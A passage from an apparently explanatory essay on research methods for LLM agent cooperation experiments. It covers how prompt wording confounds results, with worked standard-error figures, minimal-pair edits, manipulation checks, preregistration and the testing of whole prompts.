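| 100,000 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 |

With one wording per condition, the standard error never falls below about 14 points, however many games the researcher runs. Using four wordings per condition lowers that limit to about 7. The researcher can estimate the objective's effect more precisely from 100 games spread over four wordings than from 100,000 games with one. An effect of 25 points would be less than two standard errors from zero with one wording, but about three and a half with four wordings and many games.

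The usual calculation hides this problem because it treats all 100,000 games per condition as independent, which makes the standard error appear to be just 0.2 points. Lin warns against this mistake, known as pseudoreplication. A researcher who tests only a single wording also can't tell how much wording matters, and so can't correct the standard error afterwards.

The 10-point figure is invented, and a researcher can reduce the problem by writing several prompts and making the same small edit to each. Comparing each prompt with its edited version cancels out much of the effect of the surrounding wording, but the effect of the edit still varies from pair to pair. If that variation has a standard deviation of 6 points, the average effect across four pairs has a standard error of 3 points.

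### A weak test of wording and a stronger one

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* includes a test of whether wording affects cooperation, based on 25,925 simulations of six games with 41 models. The test compares only two wordings, which are described as differing only in surface phrasing. For example, the closing line changes from "Now make your decision" to "Please make your decision now". The average effect was 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers conclude that the surface wording makes no credible difference.

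An average difference of 0.7 points between two wordings is weak evidence that wording in general doesn't matter. If wordings varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, two chosen at random would still differ by 0.7 points or less about 8% of the time. These two weren't chosen at random, and if the description is right, they are nearly identical. Wording could also have opposite effects in different models that cancel out in the average.

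The same paper also includes a very different alternate prompt, which rewrites the rules in prose and introduces a "group decision-making study". In one game, the rewrite omits the remark that everyone does best if all players choose the highest effort. If the researchers used this version, they tested a much bigger change, but they also added a cue that the model was being tested and removed a hint about which action to choose. The effects of these two changes could have cancelled out.

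Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, ran a more demanding test of edited prompts. They studied how people phrase requests for advice, so the test provides no direct evidence about agents. They had a language model score requests on six dimensions, such as how densely the user packs in requirements. To check that the scores measured what their labels suggested, they planned eight kinds of edit to real requests, including padding a request with empty words and naming three brands.

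The researchers fixed their predictions before any edited prompts existed. A separate model then wrote the edits, producing 180 minimal pairs. It received plain descriptions of what to change, but not the scoring system. To pass, each kind of edit had to move the intended score in the predicted direction, move no other score further, and keep the movement of the other scores within a set limit.

Of the 24 predictions, 20 held. Padding lowered the density score by 2.12 standard deviations and the score for talking about oneself by only 0.11, which shows that at least one of them measures something other than length. Making a request sound undecided lowered a score that it was predicted to raise, so Baek and colleagues dropped that score's label. Another edit was meant to change the density of requirements, but it added words along with the requirements, so the density hardly changed and the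 researchers count the test as invalid.

They also measured the noise by scoring the same 180 prompts twice. They had set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 0, but the scores still differed by 0.03 to 0.14 standard deviations on average. The edits that passed had effects at least nine times as large as this noise.

A similar test for objectives would start with many game prompts. One edit could change "your own farm" to "all four farms together", and another could add a neutral sentence of about the same length. The researchers would predict that the first edit increases giving and that the second doesn't. They could also predict that neither edit changes the agents' answers about what their partners were told, which would test information equivalence.

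### Remedies and their limits

Minimal pairs rule out unequal wording and most compound treatments, but they don't guarantee information equivalence, as the grocery prompts show. They can also contain an action hint if the few words that change suggest what to do.

A control with no objective provides a baseline, but adding any objective to it also gives the agent an explicit goal, as in the collective-risk experiment. A second control with the opposite goal can separate the effect of having a goal from the effect of that particular goal, if the two goals call for different moves.

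Manipulation checks test whether the agent understood its objective. In the farm game, a researcher could ask a separate copy of the agent which of two outcomes serves its instructions better:

- Its own farm earns 2 units and the other three earn 1 each.
- Its own farm earns 1 unit and the other three earn 3 each.

An agent with a selfish objective should choose the first, and one with a system-level objective should choose the second, because its total is 10 rather than 5. In the interrogation game, asking the agent whom it was supposed to cooperate with could have revealed whether it thought this meant the police. A correct answer shows that the model can interpret the objective when asked about it, but not that it uses the objective when it plays. Models in the collective-risk game correctly identified which plan paid more, but played the same way whichever plan it was.

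Preregistration, which means recording predictions and analysis plans in advance, stops researchers from choosing the wording or measure that gives the best result. It doesn't fix a flawed comparison, because a preregistered pair of prompts can still be confounded. Before preregistering, researchers should therefore follow Lin's advice to "manipulate theory, not wording" and decide exactly what is supposed to change.

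Readers could identify the unequal wording in the road negotiations and the hint in OpenSocialJax only because the researchers published their prompts in full. But publishing the prompts doesn't correct a study's results, and rerunning them may be impossible if the provider has changed or withdrawn the model. Lin therefore also recommends archiving the raw outputs.

### When the whole prompt is the treatment

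A developer may reply that confounds don't matter for practical decisions. A company choosing between two complete prompts for its bargaining agent wants to know which one gets better deals. It will deploy the header, objective, tone and hints together, so it should test them together. Removing the confounds would mean testing a prompt it doesn't plan to use.

This reply is correct for that question, and Dafoe and colleagues' analysis supports it. To measure the effect of a text as a whole, researchers need only assign the versions at random and ensure that one subject's version doesn't affect another subject's response. They also need information equivalence if they want to attribute the effect to one particular feature.

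Agents that interact can violate the requirement that subjects don't affect each other. In OpenCleanup, some agents noticed that others were cleaning and decided to focus on eating apples. How much an agent cleans may therefore depend on its teammates' prompts as well as its own. A developer in this situation should treat the whole group as one subject and test different mixes of prompts, as Guo and colleagues did with zero to five cooperators. This takes many more runs because each group counts only once. Guo and colleagues ran just three episodes for each mix.

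The result of such a test also applies only to the complete prompts the developer compared. In the invented example, replacing the selfish prompt with the fair one raises cooperation by 60 points. If the developer attributes the whole gain to the fair objective and later switches back to the self-interested header, only 20 of those points will remain.
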